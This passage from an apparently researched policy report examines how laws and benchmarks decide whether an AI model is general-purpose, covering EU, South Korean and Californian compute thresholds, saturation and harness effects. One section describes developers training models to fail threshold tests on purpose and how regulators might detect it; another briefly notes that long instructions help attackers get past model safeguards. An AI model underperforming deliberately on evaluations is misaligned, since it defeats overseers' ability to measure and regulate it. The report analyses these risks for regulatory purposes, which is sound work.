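Deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all is a different problem, because the candidates include transcription tools and music generators. Factor studies leave these models out, often because they can't take the tests. Chatbots' scores in law and mathematics are strongly correlated, but that gives no reason to expect a good transcription tool to be good at either. A breadth test is therefore most useful for models like these, which existing benchmark data barely cover.

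### Contamination and deliberate underperformance

Benchmark scores can be misleadingly high or low. If test questions appear in a model's training data, a problem called contamination, the model can reproduce memorized answers instead of working them out. Kearns lists other problems, including wrong answer keys, selective reporting by developers, and large score changes when someone merely rewords a question or changes the names in an arithmetic problem.

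Hobbhahn and colleagues want developers to be able to test their own models. This requires public questions, which can more easily end up in training data. They suggest that the regulator could also keep a set of hidden questions. A model that does much better on the public questions than on similar hidden ones was probably trained on the public ones.

Developers normally want high scores, but a legal threshold gives them a reason to want low ones. A developer could train its model to fail certain questions, or run the test badly, for example by giving an agent poor tools. Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower scores, and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to detect it. They would also replace the developer's result with the regulator's if the regulator got a much better one using the same method. They expect developers' concern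 for their reputations to discourage cheating too, since customers may see a low score as a sign of a poor model.

However, the three stages make deliberate underperformance easier. In the study's data, o3-mini scored 79.2 per cent on MMLU-Pro. If its developer had lowered this to 64.9 per cent, the model's overall score would have fallen only from 3.11 to about 2.74, still far above the threshold. But o3-mini would have failed the first stage, so nobody would have calculated the overall score. A regulator could reduce this risk by giving the later tests to a random sample of models that fail an early stage.

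### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer be used to tell them apart. Akhtar and colleagues, cited by Zhu, found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated and that older ones were more likely to be. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its maximum. They thought HumanEval might be saturated by May 2025, a few months before they published a proposal that included it.

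They recommend updating the benchmarks, threshold and test instructions every six months. As the threshold rises, some older models would drop out of the high-impact group. Changing the benchmarks also makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this problem by using models tested on several benchmarks to place all the benchmarks and models on one scale. But using a single scale again assumes that one kind of ability explains most of the scores.

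Even six months may be too long. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1 per cent. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9 per cent and described the benchmark as saturated.

That score depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which lets a model keep notes as it works. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the 99.9 per cent came from OpenAI's own harness. By November, a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 per cent with the standard harness and 100 per cent with one adapted for OpenAI's models. Whether that model met an 80 per cent threshold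 would therefore depend on the harness.

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 also isn't evidence of breadth by itself. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, using an open-source system that can run offline. That is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard setup, although the competition had its own leaderboard. The winning score doesn't show that the system could also draft a contract or translate a novel.

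## How do laws use training compute to decide that a model is general?

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before the model exists, because it has to reserve the chips in advance, but it can run benchmarks only once the model exists. The European Union, South Korea and California use compute thresholds in their rules for AI models, mostly to pick out especially capable or risky models. Only the lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP in the European Commission's guidelines, is meant to show that a model is general.

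### How the Commission arrived at 10^23

To meet the guidelines' criterion, a model must pass the compute threshold and be able to generate language or turn text into images or video. The European Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It acknowledges that image and video generators usually have fewer uses, but includes them because their output can be so varied.

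The compute threshold comes from Recital 98's test of a billion parameters and an undefined "large amount of data". To turn this into a figure, officials looked at how much compute developers had used to train models of about that size. In the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), the AI Office listed four models trained with between 3 × 10^21 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and proposed a threshold of 10^22. For the final guidelines, the Commission listed eight models trained with between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and raised the threshold to 10^23.

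The Commission explained that some of the earlier examples did not represent the models that the Act should cover, because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research. It removed the two that had used the least compute, so the tenfold increase came from a different choice of examples. Neither list includes evidence of how many tasks the models could do, so the threshold reflects the size of typical commercial models and not a measurement of their breadth.

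The legal effect of the threshold also changed. Under the draft, the AI Office would have presumed that a text or image model above the threshold was general and that one below it was not, unless there was evidence to the contrary. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), which compares the two versions, notes that the final text has only "an indicative criterion". The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July 2025. According to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI* (2025), the Commission formally enacted them that November with the same criterion.

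### The arithmetic

For many language models, a simple formula gives the training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is roughly the number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token, with about two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

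A model with a billion parameters reaches the threshold when D is 10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9), or about 17 trillion tokens. The table applies the formula to five of the models that the Commission used but did not name in the draft or final guidelines.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.30 × 10^23 | Yes |
| 1.1 billion | 3 trillion | 1.98 × 10^22 | No |
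| 1.54 billion | 18 trillion | 1.66 × 10^23 | Yes |
| 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 1.56 × 10^23 | Yes |
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.52 × 10^22 | No |

The smallest model meets the compute threshold with fewer than a billion parameters, while the largest falls below it with nearly four billion. A model can therefore meet either the compute threshold or the recital's parameter count without meeting the other.

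The formula also counts text again each time the model trains on it. The 2.6-billion-parameter model had only 61 billion tokens of training data, but its developer trained it on them 164 times, for a total of 10 trillion. The 1.54-billion-parameter model used about the same amount of compute on 18 trillion tokens. Two models can therefore have nearly equal training compute even if one has seen a far narrower range of material.

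The Commission recommends the formula only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. One that has 30 billion parameters but uses 3 billion per token needs about a tenth of the compute of a dense model of the same size.

A developer can instead calculate compute from its hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

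N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the maximum number of operations each can do per second, and U is the share of that maximum they achieve. One image generator on the Commission's list took 200,000 chip-hours. With a maximum of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and a utilization of 50 per cent, the total is:

200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 = 1.08 × 10^23

In the draft, the AI Office assumed 56 per cent for the same model and got 1.2 × 10^23. At 45 per cent, the model would have fallen below the threshold.

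The Commission accepts estimates that are within 30 per cent of the true figure, as far as the developer can judge. A developer that reports 8 × 10^22 FLOP might have actually used 1.04 × 10^23. This matters less than it would for a strict limit, because the Commission can decide that a model below the threshold is general or that one above it is not.

### The Commission's own examples

The guidelines contain ten examples of models inside and outside the general-purpose class.

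| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 | Yes | Probably |
| Text model with a narrow range of tasks | 10^22 | No | No |
| Speech transcription | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Reading text aloud | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Music with sung lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Sound effects, with some poor-quality speech | 10^24 | Yes | No |
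| Sharpening low-resolution images | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Filling in damaged images | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Chess or video games | 10^24 | No | No |
| Weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No | No |

Six of the Commission's ten examples meet the criterion without being general-purpose. The Commission calls such cases exceptional and presumably chose these examples because they are awkward, so they don't show how often the criterion fails in practice.

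The two image-repair examples do not clearly fit the criterion's wording, which covers models that generate images from text. A model that sharpens a photograph may not accept text at all. The Commission nevertheless treats both models as meeting the criterion because they produce images, and then excludes them because they are narrow.

The opposite exception covers a model that does not meet the criterion but is still broad. None of the ten examples illustrates it, so a developer with a versatile model trained with, say, 6 × 10^22 FLOP has little guidance on how broad the model must be to belong to the class.

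In the draft, the AI Office suggested that a model trained only on computer code could fall outside the class because coding was a narrow set of tasks. The Commission dropped the example from the final version, which counts code as text and doesn't discuss whether a coding model is narrow. That question has become harder as coding agents have taken on more kinds of work.

### What counts towards the total

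The Commission uses two different totals. For the 10^23 criterion, a developer counts only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. For the systemic risk tier, the developer counts cumulative compute, which includes compute used for almost everything that improves the model's capabilities.

The main difference is synthetic data, meaning training material that another model has generated. If the data are not public, the compute used to generate them counts towards the cumulative total, even for data the developer discards. A developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. It doesn't have to count the compute used to generate public synthetic data, since it may be unable to tell such data from other public text.

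Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^22 FLOP to train a model and 4 × 10^22 FLOP to generate private training data. The cumulative compute is 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, but only the 8 × 10^22 FLOP used for training counts towards the general-purpose criterion, so the model falls below the threshold.

The cumulative total also includes the compute used to produce any existing parameters that a developer starts from or merges into its model. It leaves out safety tests, failed experiments, and research whose only benefit is what the staff learn from it. In distillation, the developer of the small model would count the compute used to generate the private answers it collected from the stronger model, but not the much larger amount used to train the stronger model.

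All training by the same developer after the main run belongs to the same model, even after release. A developer can therefore cross a threshold gradually, and the Commission expects it to keep monitoring the total training compute.

### The one-third rule

Companies often adapt someone else's model, for example by training it further on legal documents. The Commission wants such a company to take on a developer's duties only if the adaptation significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the adaptation took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

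In the draft, the AI Office had proposed a fixed amount, a third of the relevant legal threshold. The Commission switched to a share of the original model's compute because the same training data cost more to process on a larger model. For a dense model, the formula above shows the effect:

6 × P × (new tokens) > ⅓ × 6 × P × (original tokens)

The parameter count cancels out, so the rule applies when the new training text is more than a third as long as the original. For the model trained on 18 trillion tokens, that means more than 6 trillion. The Commission acknowledges that few adaptations come close and describes the rule as mainly for the future.

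A company that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it must instead apply a limit of one third of the legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the systemic risk tier and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. This limit can be far stricter. If the original model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a company that knew this could use 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP before the rule applied, about 50 times as much as a company that didn't.

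If the original model is in the ordinary class, the company has to document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original is in the systemic risk tier, the adapted model is too, and the company takes on all the duties.

Like the main criterion, the rule measures the compute used in training, not the breadth of the model's abilities. A company could exceed the limit by training a model only on chemistry, which might make the model narrower.

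### The 10^25 presumption

Article 51 of the AI Act sets the threshold for the systemic risk tier at 10^25 FLOP and requires the Commission to change that number when necessary to keep up with the technology.

This threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is 100 times the 10^23 FLOP threshold for the general-purpose class. A dense model trained on 17 trillion tokens of text reaches the lower threshold if it has a billion parameters and the higher one if it has 100 billion. At the chip speed and utilization that the Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100, a developer could reach the lower threshold in about 23 days with 100 chips, and the higher one in the same time with 10,000.

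A chess program trained on 10^26 FLOP would not enter the tier, because it isn't a general-purpose model.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or of learning that its model will do so. Because companies plan large training runs well ahead, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run starts. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the calculation. The deadline can therefore pass before anyone could run a benchmark on the finished model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) likewise proposed in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* that notification should happen when a developer commits the resources for the main run.

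### How a developer can contest the presumption

A developer can argue in its notice that the model is not among the most advanced, despite its training compute. It has to provide evidence, such as benchmark results or, if training isn't finished, forecasts of them. The Commission also recommends including details of the model's design, data and expected use of tools. To succeed, the arguments must "manifestly" call into question the presumption that the model is among the most advanced. This is likely to be harder the further the model's compute is above 10^25, because the Commission considers how large the excess is.

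The Commission will not accept the argument that safety measures have made a model safe enough to leave the tier. In its view, the risk still exists and the developer must still manage it, although the measures can count towards meeting the developer's duties.

The duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If it agrees with the developer, the duties end on the day it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for example if further training makes the model much stronger. Even after a successful challenge, the Commission can still designate the model later.

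### Designation below the threshold

The European Commission can designate a model that has used less than 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In its FAQ on the Act, the Commission explains that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive among the Annex XIII criteria, which could matter for the models behind AI agents.

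The duties begin when the Commission informs the developer. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment, but only with reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the developer has to wait another six months before asking again.

The Commission can also designate a model that its developer should have reported but didn't. In that case, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the developer may face a fine. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

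### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act has a class for "high-performance AI", and the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the threshold as at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative compute. Developers of these systems may have to manage risks and protect users throughout a system's life. The government chose the figure partly with American rules in mind.

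South Korea's threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and was meant to affect very few systems. When the government published a draft in September 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported that no model in South Korea or abroad met the standard yet, though the government expected some to meet it soon.

Generality plays no clear part in South Korea's use of training compute. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the country's definitions mentions a range of tasks. Compute may not be the only condition, however, since Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* describes it as one of several technical indicators.

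The Act also has a class for "high-impact AI", which depends on where people use a system. CSET's English translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists the assessment of schoolchildren as one of these areas. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* explains that a system can belong to both classes and have to meet both sets of rules. A huge model that marks homework could be one example.

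### California

California's Senate Bill 53 also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, but only for foundation models. As enacted in 2025, the law defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Schwab and colleagues treat foundation models as the broader general-purpose class and compute as an added test of capability. The law therefore requires generality through its definition and uses compute to select the most powerful general models. Like the EU's Act, it gives no method for measuring how wide a model's range of tasks is.

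The law also considers the developer's size, and its heaviest duties apply to companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. That revenue can come from any source, so two companies could train identical models and have different duties.

### What each number is for

| Trigger | What it is meant to indicate | Must the model also be general? |
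|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP, plus certain outputs (EU guidelines) | Generality | This is the indicative test |
| More than a third of the original compute (EU guidelines) | A significant change to a model | The original must be |
| More than 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | Capability equal to the most advanced models | Yes |
| At least 10^26 FLOP (South Korea) | High performance that calls for safety measures | The definition mentions no range of tasks |
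| More than 10^26 operations (California) | Capability that could bring catastrophic risk | Yes, it must be a foundation model |
| Revenue above $500 million (California) | The size of the developer | Yes, the developer must have trained a covered model |

The last column matters most for large specialized models. Suppose a laboratory trains a weather model on 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The Commission's example suggests that it would not be a general-purpose model, so the 10^25 presumption would not apply. It would also fall outside California's law if it could only forecast the weather. In South Korea, it would meet the compute test, and its narrow range of tasks would not by itself exclude it.

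## How closely does training compute track generality?

A compute threshold can indicate generality only if models with more training compute can usually do more things. This holds fairly well among different sizes of the same model, but much less well among models from different developers or years.

### The case for compute

Burden and colleagues tested two families of models at several sizes. The table gives each model's mean ability score across their four cognitive domains.

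| LLaMA model | Mean score | Distilled Qwen model | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 1.61 | 1.5 billion parameters | 2.85 |
| 3 billion | 2.35 | 7 billion | 3.68 |
| 11 billion | 2.63 | 14 billion | 4.13 |
| 90 billion | 3.63 | 32 billion | 4.40 |
| 405 billion | 3.73 | | |

Larger models score higher in both families, and Burden and colleagues report the same pattern for almost every ability they measure. However, the gains shrink as the models grow. LLaMA's score rises by one point between 11 billion and 90 billion parameters, but by only 0.1 between 90 billion and 405 billion.

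In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is currently the most suitable metric for finding general-purpose models that deserve closer scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, regulators can measure it early, and outsiders can check it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that Heim also worked on. They add that compute costs money, so a threshold puts duties on companies that can afford them, and they estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million.

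The evidence Erben and colleagues cite for a link between training compute and performance is strongest for predicting text, the task that takes up most of a language model's training. Data on 231 language models show that those trained with more compute predict text better. But compute correlates only weakly with average performance over many practical tasks, and it is not a reliable guide to performance on any one of them, such as translating a contract.

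Compute may still matter more for breadth than for skill at a single task. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 45 to 68 per cent after extra training that used only about 2 per cent of the original compute. Similar training brought a model with 125 million parameters to 63 per cent. But such small models seem to reason less flexibly across subjects than larger ones. One study they cite suggests that reasoning improves across a wider range of benchmarks at about 1.6 billion parameters, close to the one billion parameters in Recital 98.

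Compute is also harder to fake than a benchmark score. A developer can train a model to fail a test, but using less compute usually produces a worse model. The developer could still lie about how much it used. Erben and colleagues would require two estimates of training compute, one based on the chips used and the other on the model's parameters and training tokens. For 23 models with enough published information, the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A large gap would be suspicious, but a developer that understated both equally would pass.

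Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU relies on developers' own figures for training compute and has no independent technical way to verify them. Cloud companies' records could provide a check, though about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

### Compute against ability scores

Training compute tracks generality less closely when models from different families are compared. Burden and colleagues plotted ability against compute, but their chart's scale ends at 10^22 FLOP, thousands of times less than the training compute of the largest LLaMA model. It is safer to calculate compute from the number of parameters and training tokens than to read it from the chart.

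Meta trained LLaMA-3.1-405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek made the 14-billion-parameter distilled model from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Epoch AI gives 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP for the 72-billion-parameter model in the Qwen2.5 series, which implies about 18 trillion tokens. If Alibaba trained the smaller model on the same amount of text, its compute was:

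6 × (14 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) = 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP

LLaMA used about 25 times as much training compute as the distilled Qwen but scored lower, at 3.73 compared with 4.13. Only LLaMA exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold for the systemic risk tier. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 3.68, almost matching LLaMA with less than a fiftieth of the parameters.

The Qwen figure excludes the compute used for distillation. To close the gap, distillation would have needed more than 20 times the base model's compute, which is implausible for a small model already trained on trillions of tokens. A stronger objection is that the four domains omit factual knowledge, where large models have an advantage. The comparison shows that ranking models by compute can give the wrong order on these abilities, but one pair is not enough to show how often this happens.

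Adding more models is difficult. GPT-4o, for example, scores 3.90, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. But OpenAI has not published enough information to calculate the compute directly, so Epoch AI inferred it from GPT-4o's benchmark scores. Using that estimate to test whether compute predicts ability would be circular.

Epoch AI checked its method on models with known compute, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. This is some evidence that compute and benchmark performance are linked, at least among models of similar efficiency. Epoch AI did not apply the method to reasoning models such as o1 because the link may differ for them.

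### Better algorithms and data

Developers keep getting more from the same amount of compute through better training methods and data. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports estimates of this progress ranging from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

Suppose a developer needs 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain level of ability today. Three years later, the same level would take:

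- 10^25 ÷ 1.8³ = 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP at the slower rate
- 10^25 ÷ 5.3³ = 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP at the faster rate

At the faster rate, a model with the same abilities would fall below even the 10^23 criterion for the general-purpose class. Erben and colleagues explain that the true rate for the largest models is hard to establish because the necessary experiments are too expensive.

Developers of leading models have mostly used efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to reduce training compute, and the training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. The threshold is more likely to miss the smaller models that follow, which can match the previous year's leading models with a fraction of the training compute.

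### Distillation and training after pretraining

Distillation lets a developer benefit from training that someone else did. Erben and colleagues considered adding some of the stronger model's training compute to the smaller model's total, but concluded that there is no reliable way to work out how much. One public training set, UltraFeedback, drew on 17 models, and many of their developers have not disclosed how much compute they used. Erben and colleagues would not count reusable synthetic data at all, which is more lenient than the Commission's rule.

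Developers have also changed how they divide compute between stages of training. Most of it has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Erben and colleagues estimate that, after pretraining LLaMA-3.1-405B, Meta used about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train it on example answers, or roughly 1 per cent of the pretraining compute.

Reasoning models depend more on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training procedure rewards successful attempts. DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of R1's training compute after pretraining. According to Erben and colleagues, this later training improved R1's reasoning far more than its share of the compute would suggest, though they warn against generalizing from one model.

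Some training techniques use very little compute by comparison. AllenAI, a research institute, trained its Tülu 405B model on pairs of better and worse answers. This took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the original model, and helped raise the average score on a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2. A compute total counts every operation equally, so it doesn't show whether a training stage added a little knowledge or greatly improved reasoning.

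### Computation when the model runs

A model can also give better answers if it does more computation when answering. A dense model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 14-billion-parameter model that answers a question in 500 tokens uses about 1.4 × 10^13 operations. If it first works through the problem and writes 20,000 tokens in total, it uses about 5.6 × 10^14, or 40 times as many. The longer attempt may succeed where the shorter one fails, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases.

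*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the thresholds in the EU AI Act, a revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice. None of them bases a duty on this computation.

Erben and colleagues think the compute used to run a model should not count toward thresholds aimed at developers, because other companies often decide how much to use. They would count it when running the model is part of training. For example, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go by playing against itself. To choose each move, it searched through possible future positions, which took about 540 times as much compute as training the model on that move.

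Unlike training compute, ability scores reflect computation at the time of use. When o1 scored 5.33, it reasoned at length before answering. Part of the gap between a model's training compute and its score may therefore come from how the test is run, and a regulator who limited the length of answers would get lower scores for reasoning models.

### Large models with a single job

A model can also use a lot of training compute without being general, because the compute formula counts tokens regardless of their content. Large language models are general partly because developers train them on text about almost everything.

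The Commission gives the example of a narrow weather model trained on 10^24 FLOP. To make the forecasts more accurate, its developer might divide the atmosphere into smaller cells and add decades of observations. This could increase training compute tenfold, but the model would still only forecast the weather.

*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists AlphaGo, an earlier version of DeepMind's Go program, among the models above the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

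Narrow models seem to be much rarer above 10^25. Epoch AI looked for publicly disclosed audio, biology and game-playing models trained with that much compute and found none. Its list includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3, though Epoch labels their compute estimates speculative. Whether a video generator is narrow depends on how a regulator counts tasks.

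There are few large narrow models, probably more for economic reasons than technical ones. Companies have spent the most on models they can sell to many kinds of customers. If a company used as much compute to train a model only for weather forecasting or drug discovery, high training compute would become a weaker sign of generality.

### How many models exceed the thresholds?

Epoch AI has counted models above both EU thresholds.

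| Threshold | Date of count | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | April 2024 | 81, and possibly 86 more |
| 10^23 FLOP | May 2025 | At least 324 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Mid-2025 | 33, and possibly 22 more |

The totals are higher now, since developers have kept releasing large models. Epoch AI's counts were minimums even when it made them, because they covered only the models it knew about. The rise from 81 to 324 also overstates the growth somewhat, because some of the 86 uncertain models from 2024 probably belonged in the first count.

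Outsiders know little about how much compute was used to train the largest models. Epoch AI describes its estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models above 10^25. For eight of the others, it gives no figure and relies on evidence such as the model's performance and the developer's supply of chips. In its wider database, Epoch AI warns that a "speculative" estimate could be 30 times too high or too low. The estimates for six of the 33 models are no more than 20 per cent above the threshold, so a small correction could move them below it.

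The AI Act does not state how many models the 10^25 FLOP threshold should cover. Erben and colleagues infer that legislators chose it to match the most advanced models at the time of drafting. By mid-2025, the threshold covered many others. The largest estimate on Epoch AI's list was 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok-3. Only six of the 25 models with a numerical estimate had used at least a tenth as much.

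Forecasts of how many models will exceed a compute threshold vary widely. Erben and colleagues projected the number above 10^25 FLOP for three dates up to August 2026, and their uncertainty ranges ran from 25 models to about 2,000. Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in South Korea and California, by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP would reduce the number of models it covers, but only for a few years.

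### Which way should the thresholds move?

A regulator that wants a compute threshold to keep covering models of the same ability would have to lower it as better algorithms make training more efficient. If the aim is instead to keep covering only the leading models, the threshold would have to rise as training runs get larger.

The Act defines the systemic risk tier by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the 10^25 threshold. It makes no such comparison for the general-purpose class, so if developers can build an equally versatile model with less compute each year, there is a case for lowering the 10^23 threshold. However, lowering it would bring in more small specialized models, which the Commission would have to exclude one by one.

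Erben and colleagues recommend raising 10^25 to 10^26. They think a compute threshold works best when it identifies the top 10 to 20 models, partly because a regulator can only evaluate so many. They describe three ways to keep it up to date:

- A formula could tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute.
- The regulator could review the threshold at fixed intervals, and they suggest twice a year.
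- A permanent expert body could monitor the threshold and change it when necessary.

Applied to Epoch AI's mid-2025 figures, the formula would have set the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This would have covered six of the 25 models with numerical compute estimates and excluded LLaMA-3.1-405B and GPT-4o. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered only two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4.

The formula would adjust quickly, but developers could not be sure which rules would apply to a model they were planning. A leading company could also influence the threshold through what it revealed about its training runs. Fixed reviews are more predictable, but the leading models continue to grow between reviews. At the recent rate, a threshold reviewed every six months would have to allow for training compute to double before the next review.

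Erben and colleagues lean towards a permanent body, which could build expertise and respond to sudden advances. They also suggest publishing a likely range for future thresholds, since a training run typically takes two to six months.

Any increase in the threshold would leave some models that are strong for their size below it. Hooker argues that smaller models often outperform larger ones and that the link between compute and capability is becoming less predictable. Erben and colleagues reply that the Commission can still designate a smaller model individually. This is a fair answer for a few exceptional models, but if distillation made such models common, the Commission would again have to assess them case by case.

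### The debate in the EU

France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. France's Mistral is the only EU company on Epoch AI's list, with estimates of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large 2. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exclude both models.

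Governments with companies to protect supported a change, and so did the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts, who backed revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already gives developers a limited way to contest the presumption.

The Commission can change the threshold number through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. In July 2025, it planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules. By April 2026, it had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of additional models to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

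Ansari still listed 10^25 FLOP as the threshold in force in September 2026, a month after enforcement began. A developer that uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a general-purpose model must therefore notify the Commission, even though xAI used almost 40 times as much compute for a model it released in February 2025.

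## Is generality a good guide to risk?

Even a perfect measure of generality would be of little use to a regulator unless general models were more dangerous than narrow ones or called for different duties. Some researchers think generality is dangerous in itself. Others think it mainly makes models hard to regulate, that only particular abilities matter, or that generality is dangerous only in systems that are also highly capable and can act alone.

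### The case for specialization

In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) object that the AI Act restricts some specialized models more than general ones. They compare this to letting a general practitioner operate on eyes more freely than an ophthalmologist. The comparison is a little unfair, because a company that sells a tool for screening job applicants must follow the Act's high-risk rules whether its model is general or specialized.

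Their main argument is that nobody can properly check a general model. Engineers make complicated software safer by dividing it into modules, each with one well-defined job. They can test each module separately and give it only the access it needs. A translation module, for example, needs the text but not the webcam or the internet, so an attacker who takes it over gains little.

Evaluators have no complete list of correct behaviours for a model that accepts any request. Testing 500 tasks in 20 languages, with ten wordings of each, would take 100,000 tests and still miss every task outside those 500.

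El-Mhamdi and colleagues also argue that general models are easier to attack. Developers train them on huge, varied collections of web pages. They usually filter out malicious material by looking for items that stand out, but in a varied collection many harmless items stand out too. General models also accept long instructions, which give attackers more opportunity to get around the model's safeguards.

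El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider several objections to specialization. Too much of it bores human workers and can harm their health, but the researchers see no such problem for software. A harder objection is based on Stein's paradox, a result in statistics. Someone who estimates three or more unrelated quantities can expect a smaller total error by pooling the data than by estimating each one separately. A general model may therefore do each job better because it has learned from all of them. The researchers reply that pooling takes more computation and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. This reply is reasonable on computation and security, but it leaves open the possibility that specialized models would be safer but less useful.

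It is also unclear how to count tasks. If a social media company uses a language model to translate posts, the use case could be social media, translation, or predicting the next piece of text. If it is social media, the model looks very general, but encryption software looks even more general. If it is predicting text, the model has only one use.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prefer to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, though they admit this is not fully rigorous. By their count, a language model is specialized if the only function open to the public predicts the next piece of text, even though that function can produce a contract or a poem.

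Some of their evidence is also about size rather than breadth. A recommendation algorithm can have trillions of parameters but perform only one task, and they think such algorithms can threaten democracy by amplifying hate speech. They concede that even a module with limited access can be very dangerous if other software acts on its output without checking it. For example, an email assistant that sends replies automatically could spread a malicious program. Generality is therefore a better guide to how much of a model's behaviour nobody has checked than to how much harm the model could do.

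### Rules that are broad but shallow

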